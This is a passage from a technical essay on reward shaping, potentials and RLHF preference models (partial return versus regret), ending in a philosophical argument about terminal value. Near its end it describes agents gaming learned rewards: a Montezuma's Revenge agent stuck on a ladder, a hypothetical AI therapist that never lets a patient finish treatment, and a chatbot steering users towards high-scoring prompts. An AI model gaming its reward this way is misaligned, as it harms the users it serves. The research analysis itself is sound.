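The errors start equal to the original rewards and end equal to the V*-shaped rewards. In the middle row, the agent has learned what a key is worth but not yet that it can get one, so fetching the key produces a positive error of 8.

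Schulman and colleagues use these errors to estimate advantages, so that a learner can make better-than-average actions more likely. Their V is the value of the agent's current policy, which equals V* only if that policy is optimal. A single error is an unbiased estimate of the advantage if V is correct, but is generally biased otherwise. In the middle row, fetching looks better than wandering by 8, but the true difference is 0.8.

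Their remedy is to add up the errors along the trajectory, discounting them by γλ instead of γ, with λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 1, the potentials cancel, leaving the actual return minus the value of the first state. Using the middle row, the sum is then 8 for fetching and opening and 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 for wandering first, so the difference is 0.8, which is correct. With λ = 0.5, the sums are 8 and 3.6, so the difference is 4.4. A higher λ corrects more of the error in V but makes the estimates noisier, because they depend more on luck in later steps. In this method, λ is an extra discount applied to shaped rewards. When λ is below 1, the potentials no longer cancel, as with the changed discount factors discussed earlier, but here the designer accepts this to reduce noise.

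### Actor and critic

An actor-critic system divides the work between an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which evaluates them. Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, describes a critic with a fixed and an adaptive part. The fixed part assigns "primary" reinforcement, which in an animal is the product of evolution. The adaptive part learns to predict the discounted sum of future primary reinforcement. The critic combines the two into "effective" reinforcement, which is the signal that trains the actor. (Barto was struck by how closely the adaptive critic resembles dopamine neurons.)

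Effective reinforcement is the temporal-difference error. The critic therefore learns from the original reward, while the actor learns from a signal that approaches the V*-shaped reward as the critic's predictions and the actor's choices improve. Barto calls the actor's task "tactical" because the actor only has to maximise its next effective reinforcement. Doing so serves the "strategic" aim of maximising primary reinforcement over the long run. This works once the critic has learned V*, because an agent with the V*-shaped reward doesn't need to plan ahead.

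A single agent can therefore contain both reward functions. An engineer asked what the system's reward is might point to either the critic's input or its output. Barto warns against treating the actor as the whole animal and the critic as external, since both are parts of the animal.

### Estimates in place of V*

The critic has only an estimate of V*, as does any agent that hasn't already solved its task. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes an ideal reward for writing proofs, shaped with the true value of each partial proof. The shaping term is positive for each valid step, negative at the first error and zero after that. Because the true value is unknown, the paper treats this reward only as a "normative model" of a good signal and claims no guarantee of optimality.

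Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, use whatever estimate the agent has at the moment. After n updates the potential is ηV⁽ⁿ⁾(s), where V⁽ⁿ⁾ is the agent's current value function and η sets the strength of the shaping. They prove that exact updates converge if

−1 < η < (1 − γ)/(1 + γ)

The learned value then settles at V*/(1 + η) and the potential at ηV*/(1 + η), which add up to V*. The theorem as printed omits the η in the numerator of the potential, but the proof includes it. In the chest task with η = 0.05, "key" ends up with a learned value of 9.52 and a potential of 0.48.

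The proven range of η is narrow. At its upper end, the potential is (1 − γ)/2 of V*, or 5% for γ = 0.9. Shaping with all of V* corresponds to an infinite η. With η = 1 in the chest task, repeated full updates never settle, and the value of "key" ends up alternating between 4.88 and 5.12. However, an η above the proven maximum can still help. In a small grid with γ = 0.8, Adamczyk and colleagues got their best result with η about three times that maximum, which reduced the number of updates by roughly 20%.

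They also tested the method on 40 Atari games, with a neural network in place of the table and five training runs per setting. The median score rose from 45% to 60% of human level. Scores rose by more than 10% in 21 games and more than doubled in 5, but fell in 6. These counts are biased in the method's favor, because they compare the best of six values of η for each game with a single baseline. The best overall value of η was about 2, roughly 400 times the theorem's limit for the games' discount factor of 0.99, so the convergence proof doesn't explain the results.

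Part of the gain may come from an effective change in the learning rate and the scale of the rewards. Adamczyk and colleagues prove that for a simple learner of state values, their method is equivalent to learning without shaping, but with the learning rate multiplied by 1 + η and the rewards divided by 1 + η. With η = 2, the learning rate would triple and the rewards would be a third as large. The Atari learner estimates action values, for which the equivalence includes another term that acts on the advantages, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

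Wiewiora's theorem does not cover a potential that changes during learning. Adamczyk and colleagues show that no fixed potential can reproduce their updates, because the value function changes from one update to the next. A changing potential can still preserve the optimal policy. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to keep improving its potential throughout training. Bahrpeyma gives the general condition that the amount added on arriving in a state and the amount subtracted on leaving it must come from the same version of the potential. Bootstrapped shaping uses the latest version of its potential for both terms of a step, so it needed its own proof.

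### Potentials over what an agent knows

The future reward a learning agent can expect depends on what it knows as well as on the state of its environment. A Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP) represents this by including the agent's whole history in the state. The agent starts with a probability for each task it might be facing, and a learning algorithm is a policy in this larger process. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2025) extends potentials to these larger states.

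They split the value of such a state into a value of opportunity, what the physical state would be worth under the agent's initial beliefs, and a value of information, the difference made by what the agent has learned since. Suppose that the chest is equally likely to contain 10 or nothing. Holding the key is worth 5, and being without it is worth −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5. If the agent looks through the keyhole and sees the treasure, the value of "no key" rises to 8, so the information is worth 4.5. If it sees an empty chest, the value of "no key" falls to 0, so the information is worth −3.5. The average is 0.5, because half the time the agent avoids the −1 reward for fetching a useless key.

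Lidayan and colleagues prove that an extra reward is guaranteed to preserve the optimal learning algorithm for any set of possible tasks if and only if it is derived from a potential over states of knowledge. In one experiment, an outer learner trained an inner one to choose over ten pulls between two slot machines, which paid out with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. The potential was the number of pulls so far on the machine that had paid out first. Shaping with this potential sped up training without changing the final strategy. When the researchers used the same number directly as a reward, the inner learner kept choosing the machine that had paid out first, even when it was the worse one.

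If such a potential is bounded and never falls during training, it eventually leaves an ordinary learner with at most a negligible loss. In Mountain Car, a simulated car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. When the car was rewarded for its distance from the lowest point, it learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus. Using the current distance as a potential neither helped nor hurt, perhaps because the car lost the bonus each time it rolled back. The greatest distance reached so far, smoothed over training, worked best as a potential, and the car learned to reach the goal sooner.

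Lidayan and colleagues interpret many common bonuses as corrections to an agent's initial beliefs. For example, a bonus for approaching the goal makes up for starting values that are too low near it. Designers put this knowledge into the rewards because it is hard to program into a neural network before training. This is a practical use of Wiewiora's equivalence, since the bonus has the same effect as higher starting values.

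### Where the equivalence breaks down

Even the ideal potential can fail if the learner's other starting values don't suit it. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, shaped a task on a 25-by-25 grid with V* and varied Q₀. With a Q₀ of 1 or −1, the agent did not learn the task within 100,000 steps. With 0 it learned quickly but took much longer to become reliable, because actions it had never tried looked as good as optimal ones. A start slightly below zero solved this problem. (The paper gives this start as 0.01, but calls it pessimistic, which fits only −0.01.)

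This happens because, if all estimates start at Q₀, the first update raises an action's estimate only if the shaped reward is greater than (1 − γ)Q₀. With γ = 0.95, which Müller and Kudenko use in their other grid experiments, and Q₀ = −1, this threshold is −0.05. Bumping into the wall in the starting corner has a V*-shaped reward of only about −0.0045, because the goal is 48 moves away and heavily discounted. The agent therefore raises its estimate for this useless action and may keep repeating it. With Q₀ = −0.01, the threshold is −0.0005, and the agent correctly lowers the estimate. This is consistent with Wiewiora's theorem, because a primed learner that starts from V* − 1 makes the same mistakes.

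Müller and Kudenko propose adding a constant to the potential everywhere except in end states. Adding b/(γ − 1) raises the shaped reward of every step by b, except steps that end the episode. The designer can choose b to cancel both the starting values and any constant reward per step. In grids where the only reward was 1 for reaching the goal, they tried starting values of −1, 0 and 1, and only the matching b led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. In grids with a reward of −1 for every step, runs with the matching b either succeeded quickly or failed completely. The added constant had made every ending attractive, including running out of time, and some agents kept returning to the square where an earlier episode had timed out.

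They also tested the shift with neural networks, averaging over ten training runs. In Cart Pole, the agent gets 1 for each step it keeps a pole balanced on a cart. Biases of zero or less led to faster learning and a better final policy than no shaping, while any positive bias left performance near zero. With γ = 0.99, a bias of 1 lowers the potential by 100 everywhere except at the end, so dropping the pole brings an extra reward of 100. The corresponding primed learner initially expects 100 less from continuing to balance. In theory either learner can recover, but an agent that drops the pole immediately gets little chance to learn the value of balancing. In Mountain Car, where each step gives −1, the agent solved the task reliably only with biases of 0 and 1. A bias of 1, which cancels the step reward, worked best.

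Adding a constant to all rewards without an exception for the last step is riskier. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) adds a positive constant to make a network's starting values low by comparison, so that the agent avoids actions it hasn't tried. Müller and Kudenko note that this can change the optimal policy when episodes end. *Domain-Independent Optimistic Initialization for Reinforcement Learning* (2014) had already described this side effect for the opposite shift, in which subtracting 1 − γ from every reward makes starting values of zero optimistic but also encourages the agent to end the episode early. The paper's remedy in effect penalizes the agent for the steps it skipped.

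*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, states the theorem only for values stored in a table. With a neural network, the equivalence still holds if the primed learner's value is the network's output plus Φ(s) as a fixed extra term, because its errors and weight updates are then the same as the shaped learner's. But if a designer trains the network itself to output Φ before learning starts, the two learners have different weights, so an update in one state changes the values of other states differently in the two networks. Wiewiora left open whether shaping has an advantage here. It might, because the potential can be any function of the state, including one that the agent's own representation cannot express.

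The two learners also behave differently under rules that depend on the absolute size of their estimates. Suppose an agent acts at random until it finds an action it estimates to be worth at least 5. In the chest task, the primed learner meets this condition from the start, while the shaped learner never does, since its estimates never exceed 0. Clipping the rewards also makes the learners behave differently. The Atari learners of Adamczyk and colleagues, like many others, replace each game reward with −1, 0 or 1 according to its sign. Under this rule, the original rewards for fetching and opening become −1 and 1. The return is then −1 + 0.9 = −0.1, so the primed learner eventually prefers to wander. Clipping the V*-shaped rewards gives 0 for fetching and opening and −1 for wandering and waiting, so the shaped learner still goes for the treasure.

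*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) concludes that shaping and initialisation have the same effect only under "unrealistically strict conditions", because both learners must see the same samples. This is too strong for a tabular Q-learner that chooses actions by an advantage-based rule, since the shaped and initialised versions have the same probability of seeing any given sequence of samples. The conclusion is more reasonable for agents that plan with a learned model of the environment. Such an agent may recalculate its values from scratch whenever the model changes, which erases its starting values but leaves the shaped rewards in place.

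## When a learned advantage is used as a reward

A reward function learned from people's choices can resemble A* even if no one chose V* as a potential. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of segments, which are short stretches of a trajectory, and pick the one they prefer. The algorithm assumes a model of how people choose and looks for the reward function that makes their choices most likely under that model. An agent then trains on this reward function. If the model is wrong, the algorithm may learn some other quantity and use it as the reward.

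### Partial return and regret

The usual model, which Christiano and colleagues made popular in 2017, assumes that people compare partial returns, the sums of the rewards within each segment. With logistic(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), the probability that someone prefers the first segment is

logistic( sum of R in the first − sum of R in the second )

The regret model puts the optimal advantage in place of the reward:

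logistic( sum of A* in the first − sum of A* in the second )

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with a grid where each step gives −1, without discounting. One segment takes two steps towards the goal and the other two steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts that they are equally likely to be chosen. But each step away adds two steps to the path, the step itself and the one that undoes it, so the second segment has a regret of 4 and the first has none. The regret model predicts that the first will be chosen 98% of the time.

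In a deterministic task, the regret of a segment is V* at its start, minus its partial return, minus V* at its end. The regret model therefore depends on where a segment starts and ends. It agrees with the partial return model if both segments being compared start in the same state and run to the end of the episode.

The same group's 2022 study found that the regret model assigned a higher probability to a set of real human choices than the partial return model did, and that it needed fewer choices to learn a good reward function. The group doesn't claim that the regret model describes everyone. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) presents the two models as alternatives.

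In the chest task, people who judge by partial return compare −1 for fetching the key with 0 for wandering, and prefer fetching 27% of the time. People who judge by regret compare 0 with −0.8 and prefer fetching 69% of the time. If people judge by regret but the algorithm is designed for partial return, it fits the 69% by giving fetching a reward 0.8 higher than wandering, although the true reward is 1 lower. With enough comparisons, the algorithm learns A* up to an added constant and uses it as the reward.

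### Loops that gain or lose reward

Using exact A* as the reward by mistake does no harm, because it has the same optimal policies as the true reward. An agent can simply pick the action with the highest A* value in each state, which Knox and colleagues call acting greedily in their 2023 paper on this mistake.

The added constant is what causes trouble. If the algorithm adds the same number to the score of every step, no comparison between segments of equal length changes, so the data cannot rule it out. Suppose that it learns A* + 1 in the chest task:

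| | fetch | wander | open | wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0 | −0.8 | 0 | −1 |
| Learned score | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |

An agent that picks the highest-scoring action at each step still fetches the key and opens the chest. If the agent treats the scores as rewards, it gets 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 for doing so, but 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2 for wandering forever, so it wanders and earns a true return of 0 instead of 8.

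Errors that differ between states can have the same effect. Knox and colleagues trace this effect to loops, which are segments that start and end in the same state. If any loop has a positive total score and there is no discounting, an agent trained on the scores never ends the episode, because it can collect an unlimited return. If every loop has a negative total, the agent always ends the episode, even in a task where it should continue.

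The researchers tested this in 90 small grids, 60 where the best policy eventually ends the episode and 30 where it never does. They generated preferences with the regret model, using 10, 100 or 1,000 comparisons, segments of one or two steps, and choices with or without noise. Agents that greedily chose the highest-scoring action and agents trained with the scores as reward performed differently in only 75 of the 1,080 runs. In 73 of these, the total score of the best loop predicted which agent did better, and in the other two both were close to optimal. The paper's table of predictions seems to swap the two methods, judging by the reasoning in its text. When the researchers shifted the scores so that the highest in each state was exactly zero, the two methods performed the same in all 90 grids.

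They nevertheless advise against this shift, because it could change the optimal policy if people do judge by partial return. They suggest instead letting segments continue past the end of an episode, with the agent staying in the end state for a reward of 0. These extra steps anchor the other scores, because staying always scores 0. In the chest task, "open, then stay" and "fetch, then open" both have a regret of 0, so people who judge by regret should choose each half the time. If 1 is added to every score except that of staying, the totals become 1 and 2, and the model wrongly predicts that 73% will prefer the second. Training on these choices can therefore correct the constant.

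In 30 larger random grids with three-step segments, this remedy improved the agents trained on the scores with every data set size except the smallest, 300 comparisons. It moved the highest score in each state closer to zero, but not all the way. The learned scores also kept the main benefit of shaping, which is faster learning. Across 100 grids, a Q-learner trained on scores learned from 100,000 noiseless comparisons learned faster than one trained on the true reward, and slightly faster than one trained on exact A*.

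According to the presentation slides, designers should not use a learned A* as a reward, though if they deal with the constant, doing so is less bad than one would expect. The experiments do not measure how often people judge by regret, because a program that followed the regret model made every choice.

### Later versions of the regret model

If the scores are advantages, a designer can skip the reward function. Contrastive Preference Learning, which Hejna and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns a policy directly from preferences and scores segments by their optimal advantage. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) argues that this score differs from regret, because the optimal advantage Q*(s,a) − V*(s) assumes that the agent acts optimally after the action, whereas regret should use what the agent in the segment would actually do next. For example, if an agent fetches the key and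 then waits forever, its return is −1, 9 less than the optimal 8, but the optimal advantage of fetching is still 0. An algorithm that scores the fetching step by its optimal advantage treats the behaviour as if it came from an optimal agent, which can lead the algorithm to a suboptimal policy.

The preference models also differ when outcomes are random. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) compares partial return and regret with a third model, the change in expected return, which favours the segment with the better outcome even if the other shows better decisions. In the version of the chest task with an uncertain prize, opening the chest and finding nothing lowers the expected return by 10, while waiting once lowers it by 1, so someone who judges by this change prefers waiting, while someone who judges by regret prefers opening. The change in expected return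 is the transition form of the V*-shaped reward, and regret is the negative of the averaged form, so which form an algorithm learns depends on whether people take luck into account in their preferences.

### Advantages in language models

RLHF is also a standard way to train chatbots. A reward model scores each response based on the conversation so far, and the language model learns to write responses with high scores. Knox and colleagues point out that ChatGPT, Sparrow and Llama 2 were trained as if each response were a separate task, in effect with γ = 0, although a conversation can have many turns. *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (2026) still describes a single score per response as the usual practice.

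Choosing the best response one turn at a time is correct if people judge responses by regret, because the score is then an advantage that already includes the effect on later turns. If they judge by partial return instead, nothing justifies ignoring those turns. The algorithm is the same in both cases. Knox and colleagues hypothesize that the regret reading explains why the method works so well, but they did not test this on language models.

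Adding up the scores over a conversation would still be unsafe. People compare responses to the same prompt, and *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) notes that adding any function of the prompt to the scores leaves these preferences unchanged. This does not matter when choosing between responses to one prompt, but over several turns a model could gain by steering the user towards prompts that happen to have high scores.

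Other methods do without a separate reward model. The language model maximises its reward minus a penalty, with weight λ, for moving away from a reference model. The best policy π then has a known formula, which we can solve for the reward. For a response y to a prompt x, with r as the reward for the whole response,

λ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = r(x,y) − V(x)

where V(x) is the optimal value of the prompt with the penalty included. The left side, often called the implicit reward, is therefore a soft advantage like the one that Fu and colleagues' classifier learned. The same calculation works for each token, the word or piece of a word that the model writes in one step:

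λ log( π(token|s) / π_ref(token|s) ) = r + V(s') − V(s)

Here s is the text so far, and r is 0 until the last token. This is the transition form of the shaped reward, with soft values and no discounting.

Take λ = 1 and a reference model that starts with A or B, each half the time. After A, it writes a good ending with a reward of 2 or a bad one with a reward of 0, again with equal probability. After B, the reward is always 0. The value is 0.95 at the start, 1.43 after A and 0 after B:

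| Response | Actual reward | First token | Second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, good ending | 2 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 1.05 |
| A, bad ending | 0 | 0.48 | −1.43 | −0.95 |
| B | 0 | −0.95 | 0 | −0.95 |

Each total is the actual reward minus 0.95. Token A has a positive implicit reward only because it makes a good ending possible. The equations hold exactly for the optimal policy but only approximately for a real model.

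Some designers want rewards of this kind, as in the 2026 work on proof-writing in Lean described earlier. If a designer instead set the reward for each step to the proof's current chance of success, a model could earn more reward by adding unnecessary steps.

### V* as a difference and as a level

In the chest task, suppose a designer adds a bonus of βV*(s') to the reward at each step. The state of holding the key has a value of 10, so waiting there earns 10β per step, for a discounted total of 10β/(1 − 0.9) = 100β if the agent waits forever. Opening the chest still earns 10, because the end state has a value of 0 and so adds no bonus. Any β above 0.1 therefore makes the agent fetch the key and keep it forever, for a true return of −1.

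Now suppose the designer adds the difference β(γV*(s') − V*(s)) to the reward. Waiting forever gives β(9 − 10) = −β per step, for a discounted total of −10β, and opening gives 10 − 10β. Opening is better by 10 for every β, as it was in the original task. The difference rewards the agent for reaching a valuable state and penalizes it for staying or leaving, whereas adding the value itself would reward the agent on every step it stayed there.

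Marklund and colleagues study a reward that includes the level of V*. Up to scale and a constant, their conflated reward is (1 − β)R + βV*, where β, which they call the degree of conflation, is above 0 and at most 1. Their agent maximises average reward per step without discounting, so V* here measures how much more total reward the agent can expect from a state than it would get at the long-run average rate.

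Their example has three states. The "common" state gives a reward of 0, the "instrumental goal" −1 and the "terminal goal" a large reward M. In the common state, the action "move" succeeds only with a small probability ε. From the instrumental goal, it always leads to the terminal goal, and from there the agent returns to the common state. The agent can also choose to stay in either of the first two states. With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, a full cycle takes 17 steps on average and earns 19, or 1.12 per step. Relative to the common state, the instrumental goal is worth 16.76 and the terminal goal 18.88. These are the average rewards per step for three policies:

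| Policy | True reward | Level, β = 0.2 | Difference, any β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always move | 1.12 | 1.31 | 1.12 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay at the instrumental goal | −1 | 2.55 | −1 |

The policy that scores best with the level is the worst one under the true reward. The last column adds β(V*(s') − V*(s)) to the true reward. The added terms cancel as usual, so the long-run average doesn't change. The result of Marklund and colleagues is therefore compatible with the shaping theorem, which justifies using differences but not levels.

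The paper's first theorem states that for any minimum degree of conflation β, however small, the learned reward leads to the worst policy if M is large enough and ε small enough. The proof requires ε to be below β/3 and M to be above 9/β², so for β = 0.1, ε must be below 1/30 and M above 900. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since with M = 20 and ε = 1/15 the best policy changes at a β of about 0.13. M and ε are chosen after β, though. If they are fixed first, a small enough β does no harm. For ε = 1/15, a β below 0.07 is safe however large M is.

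### How reward learning produces a level

Two further theorems show how an algorithm could learn such a reward. Marklund and colleagues assume that people judge a segment by its bootstrapped return, the rewards within it plus V* at its end. The algorithm learns one reward for each state as if people judged by partial return, which counts only the rewards within the segment. If people compare single steps from the same starting state, and the comparisons link all states directly or through a chain, then with unlimited data the learned reward is V* plus a constant, which is complete conflation (β = 1). In the three-state example, the agent then stays at the instrumental goal whenever M is above (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is only about 1.08 for ε = 1/15.

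When transitions are deterministic, the bootstrapped return and regret predict the same choices between two steps from the same state, because V* at the start is the same for both. The results still differ because Knox and colleagues let the algorithm score each action in each state, so it can represent a loss relative to the best action and learn a harmless A*. With only one score per state, the algorithm can fit the choices only by giving valuable states high rewards. Fu and colleagues also learned a reward for each state, but their function had a separate shaping term that could absorb V*.

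In 2024, Marklund and Van Roy proposed an alternative that also gives value its own term. It scores segments by bootstrapped return and, as Van Roy explains, learns both the reward and the value function from the choices. The choices do not always determine the split between the two. If the reward may depend on the next state, shaping it with any Φ and subtracting Φ from the value function changes a segment's score only by −Φ at its starting state. This does not affect comparisons between segments that start in the same state.

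Marklund and colleagues prove their theorems about severe misalignment only for the three-state example. They expect the same problem wherever high-reward states are hard to revisit and valuable low-reward states are easy to revisit, but leave a general theorem to future work. They also think learned rewards are unlikely to be exact mixtures of reward and value in practice.

Their best real example is the agent that got stuck on the ladder in Montezuma's Revenge, where the learned reward was high as the agent climbed. In another game, Private Eye, an agent kept moving back and forth below a suspect's window instead of catching him, but they attribute this to a reward for almost succeeding, not to conflation. Their other examples are hypothetical. An AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder might learn from transcripts that it is good when a patient resists a compulsion for a minute.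 It could then keep asking for short exercises and never move on to longer ones, because a cured patient would no longer bring it reward.

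## The argument that the distinction depends on representation

Adding V* to the reward as a level can make an agent behave visibly worse, but adding it as a difference has no such visible effect. In the chest task, the original reward for opening the chest is 10 and the V*-shaped reward is 0, but an agent with either reward fetches the key and opens the chest. If an agent's reward specifies what it values for its own sake, these two agents have different ends, and their behaviour does not show which ends each has.

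This suggests an argument that the line between terminal and instrumental value is representation-relative, meaning that two descriptions can draw it differently while agreeing on everything the agent would do:

1. The original reward and the V*-shaped reward lead to the same optimal behaviour.
2. They disagree about which steps bring reward and which only lead to it.
3. What an agent is disposed to do fixes what it terminally values.
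4. So which steps have terminal value depends on the reward function one uses to describe the agent.

The first premise is the theorem of Ng and colleagues, and the second is arithmetic. Some decision theorists defend versions of the third, in a long tradition that treats beliefs and desires as a way of summarising preferences. The full argument is a reconstruction rather than a quotation from any one author.

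Premise 2 is about rewards and the conclusion is about terminal value, so the argument also needs the usual mapping, on which a step has terminal value if its reward is not zero. But adding the mapping creates a contradiction. Premises 1 and 3 imply that the two reward functions describe agents with the same terminal values, while premise 2 and the mapping imply that their terminal values differ. We can resolve the contradiction by making terminal value relative to a description, as the conclusion does, by dropping the mapping and looking for terminal value somewhere other than in single rewards, or by dropping premise 3 and accepting that agents who behave alike may want different things.

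### Which shaped reward the premises need

If "behaviour" means the best policy in one fixed environment, the averaged form is enough for premise 1, as Knox and colleagues proved. But dispositions include what an agent would do in circumstances that never arise. If someone moved the treasure into the open, an agent with the averaged form would go to the empty chest, and an agent with the original reward would not. By premise 3, the two agents would then have different terminal values, and the argument would fail. The argument therefore needs the transition form, which preserves the best policy even when the environment changes. With a fixed starting state, the transition form also preserves the agent's preferences between lotteries over complete trajectories.

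The transition form still fails when the discount changes. A defender of the argument can answer that the discount is part of the agent's preferences, so an agent with a new discount wants something different. Sometimes, though, the discount represents a risk that the task will end early. One can then write that risk into the dynamics as a chance of reaching an end state at each step, and the transition form works when the risk changes, as it does for any other change in the dynamics.

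Premise 2 holds for both forms. It is most striking for the averaged form, in which no action ever has a positive reward. In the transition form, luck can still bring positive rewards, but they may come at different steps from the original ones. In the voucher example, shaping moves the reward from cashing the voucher to finding it, and that difference is enough for premise 2. It is a mistake, however, to take premise 1 from the transition form and then describe the agent as if it had the averaged form. This mistake is easy to make in the original chest task, where the two forms agree on every possible step.

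The argument also works with potentials other than V*. For example, a potential of 5 on "key" turns the penalty for fetching the key into a reward of 3.5. V* makes the disagreement as wide as possible by removing the reward from every step an optimal agent takes in the chest task.

### Which reward came first

One objection is that V* is the expected return under R, so nobody can write down the V*-shaped reward without starting from R. On this view, the original reward is the real one and the shaped reward is an indirect description of it.

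The reply is that the same operation runs backwards. Suppose we start from the shaped reward, whose optimal values are all zero, and choose −V* as the potential. The optimal values become 0 − (−V*) = V*, and the rewards turn into the original ones:

| Action | Shaped reward | Subtract γV*(s') | Add V*(s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fetch | 0 | −9 | 8 | −1 |
| wander | −0.8 | −7.2 | 8 | 0 |
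| open | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| wait | −1 | −9 | 10 | 0 |

Someone who began with the second column could say that the 10 for the treasure is a product of shaping.

The symmetry is not perfect. Given the dynamics and γ, R determines V* and therefore the shaped reward, but the shaped reward doesn't determine R, because the 8 and the 10 have to be supplied separately. This doesn't help the objector much, because when one description needs extra information that we could have chosen differently, we usually suspect that the convention is in that description.

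The objector's better reply is that in an actual system only one of the two was computed from the other. A designer typed in 10 for the treasure, ran an algorithm and stored the result. That is true of the system, but the order can be reversed. When people judge by regret, an algorithm can learn A* from their choices without anyone writing down R. It is also unclear why the order should matter to what the agent wants now. If the designer deletes R after computing the shaped reward, R is no longer part of the agent, only of its history. Wiewiora's two learners raise the same difficulty, because they behave alike although one has V* in its rewards and the other has it in its starting estimates. The reply works only if what an agent wants depends on its origins or inner workings as well as its dispositions. This is the case under theories that appeal to an agent's inner workings, so those theories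 are incompatible with premise 3.

### Value in complete histories

Another objection disputes the mapping, not premise 3. The transition form lowers the return of every complete trajectory from "no key" by 8, so both agents have the same preferences between complete histories. If terminal value belongs to whole histories, shaping does not change it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* also proves that returns determine everything about the rewards for reachable steps except how the total is divided among those steps.

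Yudkowsky's account in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* supports this view. He considers a case in which saving his sister would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. He would not save her, but it would be strange to conclude that he had only ever valued her life as a means to preventing a black hole. He therefore treats "she recovers and then the Earth is destroyed" as a single outcome with a single utility. Nothing follows such an outcome, so there is no question of what it leads to. A step in a decision process is followed by something else until the episode ends, so it is not an outcome in his sense.

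He also says that an event is terminally valued if it is a term in the utility function over the total outcome. This criterion has the same problem, because a function of whole histories can be written as a sum in more than one way, with different terms. For example, the return for fetching the key and opening the chest is 8. It can be written as −1 + 0.9 × 10, which has a term for the treasure, or as 8 + 0 + 0, the value of the starting state plus two shaped rewards, which has no such term.

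We can do better by comparing histories that differ in what they contain. The third history below uses the version of the task in which the treasure lies in the open:

| History from "no key" | Original return | Transition form |
|---|---|---|
| neither key nor treasure (wander forever) | 0 | −8 |
| key only (fetch, wait forever) | −1 | −9 |
| treasure only (wander into it) | 10 | 2 |
| key and treasure (fetch, open) | 8 | 0 |

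In both columns, adding the treasure to a history makes it better, by 10 without the key and by 9 with it. Adding the key makes it worse, by 1 without the treasure and by 2 with it, because fetching the key carries a penalty and delays the treasure. By this test, the treasure is valuable for its own sake and the key is not, whichever reward function we use. The argument's conclusion is then false for objects like keys and treasures, though it remains true of rewards for single steps.

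The third history is impossible in the original task because no one can reach the treasure without the key, and the theorem does not determine the rewards for impossible steps. An agent that cared only about treasure it had unlocked itself would behave the same way in that task. To tell the two kinds of agent apart, the test has to include what the agent would do in other environments.

Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which he set out in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), is built in a similar way. An agent attaches a desirability to every proposition, and the desirability of a proposition A is the average over the fully specified possibilities w in which it is true:

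des(A) = sum over w in A of P(w given A) × des(w)

Suppose the agent in the example of the chest with an uncertain prize is sure that it will fetch the key and open the chest. The two remaining possibilities have returns of 17 and −1. "The chest contains the prize" has a desirability of 17, and "the agent gets the key" has a desirability of 0.5 × 17 + 0.5 × (−1) = 8. The 8 is an expectation, like V*. The desirability of finding the prize would also be an expectation if anything uncertain could still follow. Only the desirabilities of fully specified possibilities are not averages of others, so in this theory terminal value most naturally belongs to those possibilities.

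A common convention gives a desirability of zero to the proposition that is true whatever happens. Desirability then measures how much better or worse a piece of news is than what the agent expected. Here the agent expected 8, so subtracting 8 turns 17 into 9, −1 into −9 and 8 into 0. The 9 and the −9 are the returns in the transition form, so V*-shaping subtracts the expected value from returns just as this convention subtracts it from desirabilities. The averaged form gives 0 for both possibilities, and an agent with those desirabilities would not care whether it found the prize.

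### An agent that wants only not to err

The shaped reward also seems to describe an agent with a peculiar goal. In the original chest task, the highest reward it can get is zero, and all its other rewards are penalties for mistakes. It would seem to want only to avoid mistakes. But a mistake is a failure to get something else one wants, so this goal appears to presuppose another, presumably getting the treasure.

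The objection is fair against the averaged form, since an agent with that reward would keep opening an empty chest. In the transition form, the reward depends on what the agent finds, so this form describes an agent that cares about results.

Treating a reward of zero as neutral also contributes to the impression that the agent is anxious. If "treasure" is a state in which the agent stays forever, so that the task never ends, and 1 is added to every shaped reward, then fetching, opening and staying each bring 1, wandering brings 0.2 and waiting brings 0. This is shaping with a constant potential, which Müller and Kudenko use to shift rewards, and it raises every return by 10. The agent would now seem to delight in every correct step instead of dreading mistakes, although its preferences have not changed. The rewards therefore give no basis for either description of its feelings.

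The remaining part of the objection concerns explanation. Under the original reward, the penalties of 0.8 and 1 follow from a single treasure worth 10, a reward of −1 for the key and a discount of 0.9, whereas under the shaped reward they are two unrelated dislikes that happen to have these sizes. In a building with a hundred rooms between the agent and the treasure, the shaped reward would need a separate number for every possible detour, while the original would still need only the one for the treasure. If the simpler description is more likely to match what goes on in a mind, this favours the original, but only as a hypothesis about the mind, and premise 3 excludes such hypotheses.

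### The parallel dispute about belief and utility

Premise 3 is a form of behaviourism, and philosophers have debated a closely related view for decades. A representation theorem states that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, such as transitivity, there is a probability function and a utility function for which the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. The probability function is unique, and the utility function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. The theorem does not by itself show that these functions are the agent's beliefs and desires.

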